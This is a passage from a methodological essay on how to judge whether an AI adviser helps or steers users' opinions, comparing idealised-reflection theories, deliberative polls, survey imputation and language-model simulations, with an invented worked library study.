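Yudkowsky also has a useful term, *distance*, for how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. The other accounts tend to leave this out. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would first need long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find the wish incomprehensible. He thinks people who want to help a friend should stay at short distances, because we are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too eager to interfere in one another's lives. It can therefore be right to treat two reflective estimates of 60 quite differently, because Anna might accept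 one after a ten-minute explanation and the other only after years of study that she has no wish to do.

### Whether one mind could take it all in

Accounts that require full information face the objection that nobody could have it, even in principle. David Velleman raised an early form of this against Brandt in 1988. Brandt's process presents the facts in an ideally vivid way, but the same fact can be vivid in several ways, and knowing all the facts doesn't settle which is ideal. For example, a photograph of one starving child and a chart of a million deaths may describe the same famine, but a person who dwells on the photograph may come to want something different from a person who dwells on the chart.

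Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argues that the informed self could not compare the lives open to a person. In outline:

1. To judge between two lives, the informed self has to know what each is like from the inside, since a description may leave out what matters most.
2. Some lives can't be known this way by someone who knows about the others. Part of growing up in a closed religious community, for instance, may be never having imagined leaving it.
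3. If the informed self lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, the earlier ones colour the later ones.
4. If it forgets each life before starting the next, it experiences each one properly but is never in a position to compare them. Giving all the memories back at the end creates a new point of view, and it isn't clear why that point of view should have the last word.

Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of this debate, replies that the argument demands a judge who never errs. People often make rough rankings, and a rough ranking of lives might be good enough. Gwern also describes three theses that resist the objection. Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives two at a time and using points to settle ties and inconsistencies. Anton Tupa denies that a judge has to have lived a life in order to assess it. Gerald Beaulieu argues that a mind with enough memory could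 appreciate conflicting points of view.

How much Sobel's objection matters for measuring influence depends on the question. The objection is weak when someone is deciding how to vote on a ballot measure, because they need to understand how it would affect commuters and shopkeepers, not what it is like to live every possible life. It is much stronger when people ask an AI whether to have a child or leave a religious order, because those choices change the person who will later judge them.

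In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati takes up the second half of the problem, whether the informed self would still speak for the original person. Norlin's 1995 review illustrates Rosati's argument with someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them. If she has no empathy herself, she may not care what that self wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order the dessert that a chocolate-loving version of herself would choose. Rosati adds that a judge able to appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one would have to be so adaptable that it had no character of its own on which to base a preference.

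Norlin thinks this doesn't show that such a judge is impossible, and points out that it affects only accounts that require *all* the information. An account that requires only what the person is capable of knowing might avoid the problem. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, likewise gives up ideal preferences, which assume complete information and unlimited powers of thought, and defends informed preferences, which can rest on incomplete information and be partly inconsistent.

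Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers differently, by counting people's ideals among their motives. If the blunt woman wishes she were kinder, her informed self's advice connects with something she already cares about. Rosati's objection still applies if she has no such wish.

Railton's version requires A+, A's informed self, to want things *for* A, but it needs a further condition because wanting something for someone is not always kind. Shemmer points out that a man may want his neighbour to sweep their shared path more often without caring about the neighbour at all. Requiring A+ to be benevolent would make the account circular, because benevolence means promoting a person's good, which is what the account is supposed to explain. Shemmer instead requires A+ to give only advice that A could in principle have reason to accept, since advice without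 such a justification becomes an imposition. For example, if A+ has gone through a religious conversion that the evidence permits but does not require, A+ can't simply prescribe the same conversion to A.

This is a sensible minimum for researchers too. If nobody could explain to Anna, or to someone she has good reason to trust, why she should end up at 72, 72 is a poor standard for judging her adviser.

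### Choosing how to idealise

Even if the informed self is possible and does speak for the person, it is not obvious why anyone should improve people's judgement before consulting it. David Enoch raised this question in 2005, in a passage that Gwern quotes. We make sure that a watch has a good battery because the time does not depend on the watch, so a failing watch can get it wrong. If the watch's reading *made* it three o'clock, a flat battery would not matter. Most idealising theories hold that a person's improved attitudes make things good for that person, so these theories can't justify the improvements as a way to detect value that was already there.

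The example of Fred's boxes offers a partial reply. Fred wanted the diamond all along, so correcting his mistake about the boxes helps him get what he already wanted. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts this but argues that it covers only the easy cases. Most people's values are a mix of conflicting intuitions, habits and half-held principles. Reflection is supposed to make them coherent, but there are many ways to do that, and information alone is not enough to choose between them.

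One of his examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic but reliably turns its readers into egoists. A committed altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Her reflective view is egoism if careful reflection includes reading the novel, and altruism if it doesn't. She would call the novel brainwashing before reading it, but afterward she would say it had opened her eyes. A researcher who compiles a reading list for "careful reflection" on a moral question makes this kind of choice with every item.

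Carlsmith considers three possible sources for the right reflection procedure and finds problems with each. First, one procedure might be right for everybody, whatever they think of it. But any procedure detailed enough to give an answer has to specify how much weight to put on simplicity, on intuition or on a calm mood, and the facts don't determine those weights. Second, the right procedure might be the one the person actually favours. But people are often as torn about how to reflect as they are about the question itself, and this option implies that they can't be mistaken about how to reflect. Third, it might be the procedure they would favour once idealised, which is circular. Requiring the idealised person to approve of the process does not help much, since someone brainwashed into egoism may well approve of the brainwashing.

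So the experimenter makes a value judgement in choosing the conditions under which the person reflects. The person still reaches their own answer, but the standard is less purely their own than it first appeared.

Carlsmith doesn't conclude that reflection is useless, because different procedures may converge on the same answer. Where they don't, they may still agree about a lot. For example, almost no version of Anna that has thought carefully will want to spend her life eating bricks. He also suggests that reflection partly creates a person's values instead of uncovering them. If he is right, there may sometimes be no fact, before Anna reflects, about what she would conclude. Her adviser would then be helping to form her view, because there would be no hidden view for it to reveal or distort.

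### Two careful paths to different answers

Even a single agreed procedure can have more than one result. Suppose that Anna rates the claim that well-off people should give away a tenth of their income, and starts at 40. She will consider two arguments:

- The rescue argument: anyone who would ruin a suit to save a drowning child should also pay to save a distant one. Heard first, it raises her rating by 26 points.
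- The own-life argument: people may build their lives around their families and projects, and need not treat every pound as owed to strangers. Heard first, it lowers her rating by 8 points.

Whichever argument comes second has half its normal effect, because she weighs it against a principle she has just accepted.

rescue first: 40 + 26 − 4 = 62

own life first: 40 − 8 + 13 = 45

On the first path, Anna accepts that great need outweighs convenience, and then treats her own projects as a limited exception. On the second, she accepts that her life is largely her own, and then treats the drowning child as a rare emergency with little bearing on regular giving. She spends the same time on the same arguments on both paths and makes no logical error, but her conclusions are 17 points apart.

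If the gap came from tiredness or forgetting, she could close it by going over both arguments again, but here she would do so already holding one principle or the other. A researcher could try to remove the effect of order by calculation, but the result depends on the method. Giving both arguments full strength puts her at 58, giving both half strength puts her at 49, and averaging the two paths puts her at 53.5. Choosing among these methods is another value judgement of the kind Carlsmith describes. The problem also grows quickly with the number of arguments, since ten can come in more than 3.6 million orders.

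The standard is then a set of outcomes instead of a single number. This is different from a margin of error. When the invented case had a reflective estimate of 60 ± 6, the margin of 6 came from uncertainty about a single answer, and better evidence would have reduced it. Here, even perfect knowledge of Anna would leave both 45 and 62 in the set.

Suppose that everyone in the invented case is like Anna and would average 41 without help. One adviser leaves its users at 56 and another at 75. The table divides each adviser's effect according to whether it brings people closer to the two reflective endings.

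| Part of the scale | Relative to 45 | Relative to 62 | Points, adviser ending at 56 | Points, adviser ending at 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 to 45 | Closer | Closer | 4 | 4 |
| 45 to 62 | Further | Closer | 11 | 17 |
| Above 62 | Further | Further | 0 | 13 |
| Total effect | | | 15 | 34 |

Nobody can say whether the first adviser took people too far or not far enough, because it left them at 56, which is 11 points above one careful conclusion and 6 points below another. The first 4 points of the shift moved people closer to both conclusions, and the other 11 moved them closer to the higher one but away from the lower one. A critic who calls this steering because 56 is above 45, or a company that calls it help because 56 is close to 62, has chosen one conclusion as the standard without defending the choice.

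If no other careful path leads higher, the second adviser overshot by at least 13 points and perhaps by 30, and its final 13 points count as steering whichever path is right. That conclusion no longer follows if the company can show that a third reasonable order of arguments ends at 80, so it is worth looking hard for paths with extreme endings before relying on the edge of the set.

Welfare economists have a similar way of handling choices that vary with how options are presented. Fumagalli describes the approach of Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who count one option as better than another only if people never choose the second when the first is available. When choices vary and no demonstrable mistake explains why, the approach leaves open which option is better. If people would pay different amounts for the same thing in different settings, it gives a lowest and a highest figure.

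Yudkowsky tentatively suggests a related asymmetry, in which it takes less agreement among people's extrapolated wishes to rule something out than to steer people toward a particular outcome. By that reasoning, a developer could use the reflective set to stop an adviser from moving people to 75, but not to train it to move them to 62.

An adviser can still have steered people whose endings fall inside the set. Suppose that, without the adviser, half of people would meet the rescue argument first and half would meet the own-life argument first, and their endings would average 53.5. An adviser that always opens with the rescue argument brings everyone to 62. It has told them nothing false, and they all hold a view they could have reached by careful reflection, but it has changed which view half of them reached. To detect this, a researcher has to compare how people's endings are distributed,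 or have the adviser present the arguments in random order and see how much the endings change.

### Whether reflection can include advisers

So far Anna has reflected alone, but few people settle a hard question that way. They talk to a spouse, ask a doctor, read what others have written and argue with friends. Yudkowsky insists that extrapolation should include such contact, rather than working out what each person would become if they made their decisions alone in a "padded cell". Wide reflective equilibrium also depends on other people, since someone has to come up with the rival outlooks. In the deliberative polls that Hewitt and colleagues used as a standard, participants questioned experts and talked to one another.

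A standard that left out other people would also be strange. On her own, Anna might never think of the rescue argument, or might keep returning to the first objection that occurred to her without resolving it. Recommender researchers imagined a user who could take in all the available content, and that user would have encountered an enormous number of other people's opinions.

If reflection includes consulting advisers, the reflective conclusion is what the person would think under the right kinds of influence, rather than under none, and someone has to say which kinds are right. This makes the standard much less useful for separating people's own views from those that others gave them. For example, a good teacher's influence is part of how Anna came to hold her considered view.

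The person's reflection should not include talking to the AI adviser under study, even though people now reflect with chatbots as they once did with friends. If Anna's reflection consists of talking to that adviser, her reflective conclusion is whatever she thinks afterwards. The adviser that leaves its users at 56 would be measured against a standard of 56, and the one that leaves them at 75 against a standard of 75, so neither could ever fail.

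Excluding the adviser under study removes the circularity, but the bias remains if the other advisers share its leanings, as different companies' models often do. A stronger requirement is that the conclusion should not depend heavily on any one source. Suppose that Anna reaches 60 after consulting a priest, an economist, two friends and a chatbot, but would have reached 58 without the chatbot and 45 without the economist. Her heavy dependence on the economist is a reason to check the economist's advice, but it doesn't prove that the advice misled her, because the economist may have been the only one who knew the relevant facts.

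Another test is whether an adviser could have brought Anna to the opposite conclusion just as easily. Carlsmith discusses a similar criterion, under which persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. The chatbot that Liu and colleagues tested seems to do poorly on this test, since it could lead people toward right and wrong answers alike. A conversation with such a system gives little evidence of what a person would conclude after reflection, unless someone has checked whether the system is leading people toward the right answer.

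Carlsmith points out that this test is too crude to use alone. Most people love the town they grew up in and would have loved a different one just as much, and few would call that attachment brainwashing. The egoist novel, by contrast, passes the test easily, because it influences readers only through its content.

People can still agree on much of what makes influence acceptable during reflection: the sources are accurate and open about whose interests they serve, they disagree with one another where informed people disagree, and the person can question them, leave them and come back. A researcher who builds a reflective standard must write these conditions down before looking at what the adviser's users concluded. Otherwise the researcher can too easily admit only the influences that lead to the adviser's answer.

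## Estimating a reflective conclusion

Nobody can observe what Anna would conclude after ideal reflection, so a researcher who wants a number has to use a proxy. Other people can deliberate in her place, a statistician can calculate how better-informed people with her background would answer, or a model can predict slow judgements from quick ones. The researcher can also ask Anna again later. These methods differ widely in cost and are prone to different errors.

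### Letting other people deliberate

The most direct method is to gather people like the adviser's users, give them balanced material and time to discuss it with each other, and record what they conclude. Deliberative polls, which Hewitt and colleagues used as their standard, are the best-developed version of this method.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on a large deliberative poll called America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 randomly selected American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They met in moderated groups of about 13 and put their groups' questions to panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Before and after the weekend, they rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10 in confidential questionnaires. They never voted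 as a group, which reduced the pressure to go along with the others. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without receiving the briefing material or joining the discussions.

Some views changed a lot. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while Democratic opposition rose from 58% to 75%. Democrats' average rating of a Green New Deal hardly changed, going from 8.1 to 7.9. The control group changed very little, so neither the news nor answering the questions twice can explain the large changes.

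A researcher can't always use the panel's final average to estimate the reflective conclusion of the adviser's users, because the users may start from a different average. Suppose a panel rises from 45 to 66 while its control group rises from 45 to 46, so that deliberation added 20 points. If the users would have averaged 41 with no assistance, their reflective estimate is 41 + 20 = 61, assuming deliberation would affect them as it affected the panel.

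Handing out only the briefing booklet would cost much less but might give a different answer. Fishkin and colleagues note that in earlier polls, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all.

The changes in opinion also fade. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up survey of the participants in July 2020, ten months after the weekend. It uses a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative) that combines the answers on the 26 proposals that most divided the parties.

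| Issue | Before | Straight after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All five | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Most of the change in participants' views on immigration, foreign policy and the economy had gone. The lasting effect on the overall score seemed to disappear once the researchers allowed for changes in the control group. The weekend did affect behaviour, since participants still differed from the control group a year later in whether and how they voted.

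Fishkin and colleagues treat the score straight after the weekend as the considered one, because people then had the arguments fresh in mind. Later, they argue, memories fade and people return to their usual friends and media. This is reasonable, because forgetting the reasons for a conclusion doesn't make it wrong. But the same figures would appear if social influence had changed people's answers during the weekend and worn off once they got home. One way to tell these explanations apart would be to remind participants of the arguments after ten months, without bringing them together, and see whether they return to their earlier conclusion. Until someone does this, it is safer to report both scores.

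A deliberative poll's characteristic error comes from its organisers, who choose the questions and the briefing materials. In America in One Room, experts with opposing views and an advisory committee checked the materials for balance. This protects against omissions that one side would notice, but not those that both sides share. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) adds that participants can only choose among options that someone else fixed in advance. For example, a panel asked whether to raise or lower a tax can't conclude that the town should replace it.

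Polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, among other issues, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. Immigration was also the issue on which America in One Room had moved people furthest.

A researcher should take the spread of opinion from the poll as well as the average. In the study by Hewitt and colleagues, AI conversations and deliberation tended to move average opinion the same way, but the standard deviation of people's ratings, on an 11-point scale, fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the AI conversations. The rise was not clearly larger than in the group that chatted about travel, so the AI may not have caused it. Even so, the conversations showed no sign of bringing people's opinions closer together as deliberation had.

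### Imputing informed opinion

A deliberative poll covers a few dozen questions at great expense. Ordinary surveys have covered thousands, and some of them also test what people know about politics. The political scientists Larry Bartels, in 1996, and Scott Althaus, in 2003, used such surveys to calculate how a fully informed public would vote or answer. Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The Case for Modelled Democracy*, explains the procedure and proposes that countries might one day use it to decide elections. It works as follows:

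1. Ask a large sample for their opinions, their background (such as age, income, religion and party) and the answers to some factual questions about politics.
2. Fit a model that predicts each opinion from a person's knowledge score and background.
3. Raise everyone's knowledge score to the maximum and leave the rest of their details alone.
4. Calculate each person's new probability of holding the opinion, and average these probabilities.
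5. Subtract the share of people who actually hold the opinion. The difference is called the information effect.

A simple version of the model in the second step is:

log-odds of support = a + b × knowledge + c × background + d × knowledge × background

The last term allows knowledge to push different kinds of people in different directions. In an invented town that must vote on a ballot measure, half the residents rent and half own their homes:

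| | Share who are well informed | Support among the informed | Support among the uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 20% | 70% | 50% |
| Homeowners | 60% | 40% | 45% |

Actual support is 48%. If everyone answered like the informed residents in their own group, support would be the average of 70% and 40%, or 55%. Polling only the informed residents would give 47.5%, because three-quarters of them own their homes. The imputation corrects for this by keeping the town's actual mix of residents.

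Althaus found that full information would change support by an average of 6.5 percentage points across survey questions. The average change for individuals was larger, at 12.8 points, because some individual changes cancel out in the total. Bartels found that Democrats did almost two points better in six American presidential elections, and incumbents almost five points better, than they would have done with fully informed voters. The same candidate would still have won each election.

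These figures measure the effect of information only if the informed and uninformed people in each group would agree once they knew the same things. They may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as curiosity, verbal ability or their parents' politics. If such differences account for half of each gap in the invented town, informing the uninformed renters would raise their support from 50% to 60%, not 70%, and informing the uninformed homeowners would lower theirs from 45% to 42.5%. Support in the whole town would then be 51.5%, and the imputed effect would be twice the true one.

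In *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, Sekhon tested the causal claim by following the same people through a campaign and matching voters who became better informed with similar voters who did not. In the United States, the two groups' voting intentions differed in September, but they voted alike on election day. In Mexico's 2000 election, differences remained. The American result could mean that knowledge matters less than the raw gaps between informed and uninformed voters suggest, or that campaigns give uninformed voters enough cues to catch up. Either way, imputing votes from the raw gaps would exaggerate how differently Americans would vote if they knew more.

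Matching also leaves some doubt, because it can balance only the variables the researcher has measured. *Does inattention to political debate explain the polarization gap* used matching to estimate how attention to debates in the US Congress relates to polarisation, then ran a survey experiment on the same question and got a contrasting result.

The choice of background details also affects the estimate. Ahlstrom-Vij applied the method to British voters' reports of how they had voted in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. In the sample, 49.4% said they had voted to remain. The estimate for a fully informed public was 54.5% with the standard set of details, 55.7% without party and union membership, and 51.9% when the model also held people's authoritarian attitudes fixed. Ahlstrom-Vij generally prefers to leave such attitudes out, because learning more about politics might change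 them, and holding them fixed assumes that it wouldn't.

Althaus objects to deliberative polls because a weekend is too short to acquire the habits of mind and background knowledge of a well-informed person. Imputation avoids this problem by using people who already have those habits and that knowledge, but it can't show what anyone would conclude after talking to people who disagree. In *Knowledge and collective preferences*, Sturgis (2003) applied both methods to the same respondents, and both indicated that political awareness has a strong impact across several policy areas. Comparisons like this are valuable because the two methods have different weaknesses.

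Imputation has a more basic difficulty with moral questions, because there is no agreed test of whether someone has understood the arguments about, for example, giving to strangers. Political knowledge is easier to test, since someone who can name the Speaker of the House has probably learned a lot about politics.

### Predicting slow judgements from quick ones

A researcher can learn little about Anna in particular from deliberation by others or from imputation. If the researcher had both quick and slow answers from many people, they could train a model to predict a person's slow answer from their quick one, and then apply it to Anna's quick answer.

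*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) describes an early attempt to predict people's slow judgements. Evans, in *Predicting Slow Judgment*, calls a judgement slow if it takes a long time because it requires things like step-by-step reasoning, experiments or discussion with experts. According to a summary by FHI, the Oxford institute that published the 2018 report, participants used an app to answer estimation questions, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, and to judge whether politicians' statements were true. They answered better when they had more time. The researchers then compared how well several algorithms predicted the slow answers, including collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's answers from those of people who have answered similarly.

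These tasks had right answers, so the researchers could check that slower judgements were better, which can't be done in the same way for a moral question. The app no longer exists, and researchers who try something similar today use language models, which can process both the arguments and the ratings.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six such models against a 2017 deliberative poll in which a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each model, the researchers created 498 simulated citizens from real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated citizens answered the survey, read summaries of both sides' arguments, and debated in groups of six for three rounds.

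| Share wanting to resume, among those choosing a side | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| Lowest and highest of the six models | 28.7% to 89.0% | 34.0% to 63.3% | 30.6% to 49.1% |
| Average of the six models | 54.8% | 45.5% | 41.5% |

After discussion, the models missed the real panel's answer by between 10 and 29 percentage points, and all six had a majority on the wrong side. Someone who predicted that the real panel's answer would stay the same as in its first survey would have missed by 2.2 points.

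In the debates, the simulated citizens responded to one another, gave reasons for both sides and often changed their minds. But when Jang and colleagues reran the exercise so that each citizen saw only its own earlier contributions, the final shares differed from those after debate by at most 9 points. Most of the movement therefore seems to come from how the models generate opinions, and little from the exchange of arguments.

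Giving each simulated citizen the respondent's actual first answer brought the results closer to the real panel, mainly because the models stuck to the side they were given. A predictor like this looks accurate whenever people barely change their views, as in Korea, and fails when they change them a lot, as American Republicans did on refugees. Researchers should therefore compare any predictor with a forecast of no change, and include test questions on which deliberation is known to have changed people's views.

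The Korean test was hard for the models in some respects. They knew only five things about each person, the researchers had switched off their reasoning modes, and three short rounds of debate are a poor substitute for a three-day session with experts. A stronger system with more information about each person might do much better, but its predictions would need to prove accurate on real deliberation before anyone used them to judge an adviser.

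### Asking the person again

Researchers can also ask the adviser's users for their views later, under conditions that make a careless or manipulated answer less likely to persist. There are three common suggestions.

The simplest way to estimate a reflective conclusion is to wait and measure again. Suppose the adviser's users average 56 straight after the conversation and 50 a month later, while people with no assistance stay at 41. The gap between the groups has fallen from 15 points to 9. It could have narrowed because flattery wore off or because people forgot good arguments. The effects of both AI persuasion and deliberative polls fade, so fading alone is poor evidence of manipulation.

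A more demanding test is to present the strongest opposing case and ask again. People who hold the opposing view should write it, since the adviser's developer has no reason to make it strong. But if the average falls from 56 to 49, it may have fallen only because the opposing case came last, so the researcher also needs a group that reads both cases in random order without talking to the adviser.

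The third option is to disclose how the developer tuned the adviser. If users learn that it had instructions to favour the claim and their average falls 5 points to 51, those 5 points depended on what they had believed about the adviser. But 51 isn't necessarily the better-considered view, because people who feel tricked may reject sound arguments along with bad ones.

If a view survives all this, the person has endorsed it, and that counts for something. The difficulty is that the adviser may have changed the standards by which the person judges. Kanwal and Tran provide a useful way to see the problem. Their condition for "reflective endorsement" is:

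D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole path the person has followed, including what happened and how their beliefs and preferences changed. θ_T stands for their preferences at the final time T. D measures how dissatisfied they are with the path when they look back on it with those final preferences. It would be high if they could easily name a change they would have preferred. ε is the most dissatisfaction the designer will accept.

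Suppose Clara asks an adviser whether to take a demanding job in another city. At first she gives friendship 70% of the weight in her decisions and her career 30%. Over several months of conversation, these weights swap.

| | Career | Friendship | Score by her first weights | Score by her final weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 4 | 8 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Take the new job | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | 6.9 |

Clara takes the job. Looking back, she prefers it to staying by 1.7 points, so she has no regrets and the adviser passes. The job was worse by 2.7 points under her first weights. We can't tell from her endorsement whether she has learned what matters to her or the adviser has talked her out of caring about her friends, since she would feel equally satisfied in both cases.

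Judging by Clara's first weights would be no better, because it would treat any real growth as damage. Kanwal and Tran instead combine endorsement with other conditions. One is the cap on influence described earlier, which would count the change in her weights as influence but needs a baseline of its own. Another is that the adviser should not be expected to increase errors in the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences. This would rule out an adviser that exaggerated the salary, but not one that changed how much she valued friendship. Whether she endorses the change also depends on when she is asked, since she may be content after one year and regret the move after ten. Kanwal and Tran mention assessing endorsement over a period instead of on a single date.

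Asking the question can also change the answer. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, and judged the same medical treatment differently when researchers described its results in terms of survival instead of death. So a user who has defended a view to a researcher may stand by it partly because they defended it.

Later rejection is usually stronger evidence than later endorsement. Suppose 90% of people an adviser helped would endorse the result a year later, compared with 80% of people it steered. If help and steering seemed equally likely beforehand, an endorsement raises the probability of help only from 50% to 53%. A rejection raises the probability of steering to 67%, because steered people are twice as likely to reject the result. This imbalance occurs whenever most people end up content with their views, however they came by them.

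### When an AI makes the estimate

An AI can estimate in seconds what any person would conclude about any question, but the estimate is almost useless if that AI is the adviser itself. The considerations that led it to bring people to 56 will probably also lead it to predict that careful people end up at about 56, so it will seem to have done its job perfectly.

A little algebra shows why using a different AI is only a partial remedy. Let R be the average that people would really reach on reflection, s an error that both systems share, and a and j the errors peculiar to the adviser and to the AI that judges it:

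where the adviser leaves people = R + s + a

the judge's estimate = R + s + j

measured gap = a − j

The shared error, s, cancels. Suppose R is 48, s is 7 and a is 1, so the adviser leaves people at 56. A judge with no error of its own would estimate 55, and the adviser would seem 1 point too high when it is actually 8 points too high. Averaging many judges reduces j but does not reduce s.

The Korean results suggest that s can be large. The six models came from several companies, yet after discussion they all erred in the same direction. Their average was almost 18 points below the real panel, a larger error than four of the models made individually. Models may also favour their own work. Jang and colleagues had GPT-6-sol rate how well its simulated citizens justified their positions, and it gave them 2.75 out of 3. Two models from other companies rated the same debates at about 1.95. An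 independent judge can remove this favouritism but not an error that all the models share.

An adviser can also influence the estimate indirectly. Organisers may use it to draft the briefing materials for a deliberative panel, or participants may consult it in the evenings. In an imputation, many of the well-informed respondents may have learned about politics from it. A researcher who doesn't check for this can end up measuring the adviser's influence against a baseline it has already affected.

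The best protection is human deliberation that the AI has had no part in. Hewitt and colleagues avoid AI estimates by comparing the models' influence directly with the polls. When human deliberation on every question is too expensive, a researcher can have people deliberate on a random sample and use the results to correct the AI's estimates for the rest. Suppose the AI's estimates are too high by an average of 7 points on ten such questions, and the errors have a standard deviation of 5. A new estimate of 55 would then be corrected to 48, with a 95% range of about 12 points either way if the errors roughly follow a bell curve. The range is wide partly because ten questions provide limited information about the AI's errors.

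The researcher should keep the human results unpublished until the AI has made its estimates, because a model's training data may include the results of any famous poll. All six models in the Korean study had learned which side the real panel recommended. Their simulations were still poor, and giving the plant a fictional name made little difference, but on another question a model might repeat the published result. The researcher should also keep the results out of training, and Hewitt and colleagues warn against using their own benchmark as a training target.

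### Stating the estimate as a range

An estimate of a reflective conclusion has at least two kinds of uncertainty, and researchers usually report only the smaller one. Sampling error is easier to calculate. If 500 people deliberate and their final ratings have a standard deviation of 30, the 95% interval for their average is about 2.6 points either way, assuming their answers are independent. But people in the same discussion group influence one another. If each group has 13 people and a tenth of the variation is between groups, the formula for cluster designs widens the interval to about 3.9 points either way.

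The other kind of uncertainty comes from the method, and no number of participants will reduce it. For the European referendum, changing the background details moved the imputed result by almost 4 percentage points. In America in One Room, the choice between measuring straight after the weekend and ten months later changed the immigration score by 0.84 on a scale of 0 to 10. A careful report gives each reasonable version separately and then a range that covers them all. The reflective estimate of 60 ± 6 in the invented case could have come from figures like these:

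| Method | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberating panel, straight after | 62 | 58 to 66 |
| The same panel, ten months later | 58 | 54 to 62 |
| Imputation, three sets of background details | 57, 59 and 61 | 55 to 63 |
| All of these | | 54 to 66 |

The rows rest on different ideas of what reflection involves, so averaging them and reporting something like 60 ± 2 would wrongly treat them as repeated measurements of the same quantity. The average is no better justified than the rows are. The combined range isn't a 95% interval either, because nobody knows how likely all the methods are to err in the same direction.

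The range also applies to an average, not to a person. If the endings of people like Anna have a standard deviation of 20 points, a prediction for her has to allow about 40 points either way. A study could therefore show that an adviser moves its users too far on average without showing whether it moved Anna too far.

A full statement of the estimate includes the people, the conditions and the date as well as the numbers. An example is *adults in this county, after a weekend of discussion with briefing materials that both campaigns approved and without using AI, would average between 54 and 66 in spring 2026, and the lower end reflects their views ten months later.* Adding a method can widen such a range but never narrow it, and the reverse is true of dropping one, so the researcher should choose the methods and publish the range before anyone knows what views the adviser's users ended up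 with.

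## Calling a shift steering or help: a worked study

In its full study, the library from the earlier example asks 2,000 visitors how far they agree with a local ballot measure, from 0 to 100, and their ratings average 40. It randomly assigns 400 visitors to each of five arms and asks them again two weeks later. In one arm, visitors talk to the library's own desk staff. In another, they talk to the same AI, instructed to present both sides and recommend neither. These comparisons replace the outside expert and the older model version used earlier, so the averages also differ from the earlier ones. Every figure about the library is invented.

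| Arm | Average final rating | AI adviser (56) minus this arm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 41 | 15 | 12.2 to 17.8 |
| Web search | 50 | 6 | 3.2 to 8.8 |
| Human adviser | 52 | 4 | 1.2 to 6.8 |
| Differently tuned model | 47 | 9 | 6.2 to 11.8 |
| AI adviser | 56 | | |

The intervals assume that ratings have a standard deviation of 20 in every arm.

Compared with no assistance, desk staff raised agreement by 11 points, a web search by 9, and the even-handed version of the AI by 6. The adviser raised it by 15, so tuning accounts for 9 of those points. These comparisons don't show whether people should have ended up at 56.

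### Where the verdict switches

To judge that, the library needs a reflective estimate. The table shows how far each arm's average would be from three possible values.

| Arm | Average | Distance from 58 | Distance from 50 | Distance from 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 41 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Web search | 50 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Human adviser | 52 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Differently tuned model | 47 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
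| AI adviser | 56 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

If careful reflection would bring these people to 58, the adviser leaves them 2 points away, closer than any other arm does. If reflection would bring them to 48, the adviser leaves them 8 points away, and they would have ended up closer with no assistance.

If the reference point is 50, the verdict depends on the baseline. People end up 6 points away with the adviser and 9 points away with no assistance, so the developer can say that the adviser helped. But a search would have brought them exactly to 50, so a critic can say that the adviser steered them 6 points away. Both descriptions are correct. If the library already offers a search engine, the critic's comparison is the one that matters for the library's decision.

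The point at which the verdict switches is easy to find. Let R be the reflective estimate, a the adviser's average and b the average under a baseline, with a higher than b. The adviser leaves people closer when R is nearer to a than to b, which happens when R is above the midpoint:

R > (a + b) / 2

| Baseline | Calculation | The adviser leaves people closer if R exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | (41 + 56) / 2 | 48.5 |
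| Differently tuned model | (47 + 56) / 2 | 51.5 |
| Web search | (50 + 56) / 2 | 53 |
| Human adviser | (52 + 56) / 2 | 54 |

Suppose the library's methods for estimating reflection give a range of 46 to 60, which contains all four switching points. At 46 the adviser is the worst of the five arms and at 60 it is the best, so we can't tell from the study whether the adviser moved people far enough in the right direction or too far.

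A narrower range would not necessarily help, because the result depends on where the range lies. A range of 56 to 76 is wider than 46 to 60, yet it would favour the adviser over every baseline. It therefore makes sense to calculate the switching points before seeking a more precise estimate. With 400 people per arm, the switching points have a sampling error of about 1.4 points either way, so a range that ends just beyond one of them leaves the result uncertain.

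Using the midpoint also assumes that being too high is as bad as being too low. If the library thought excessive agreement was twice as bad, then for R between the two averages, the adviser would beat no assistance only if 2 × (56 − R) < R − 41. The switching point would rise from 48.5 to 51.

### Two people behind the average

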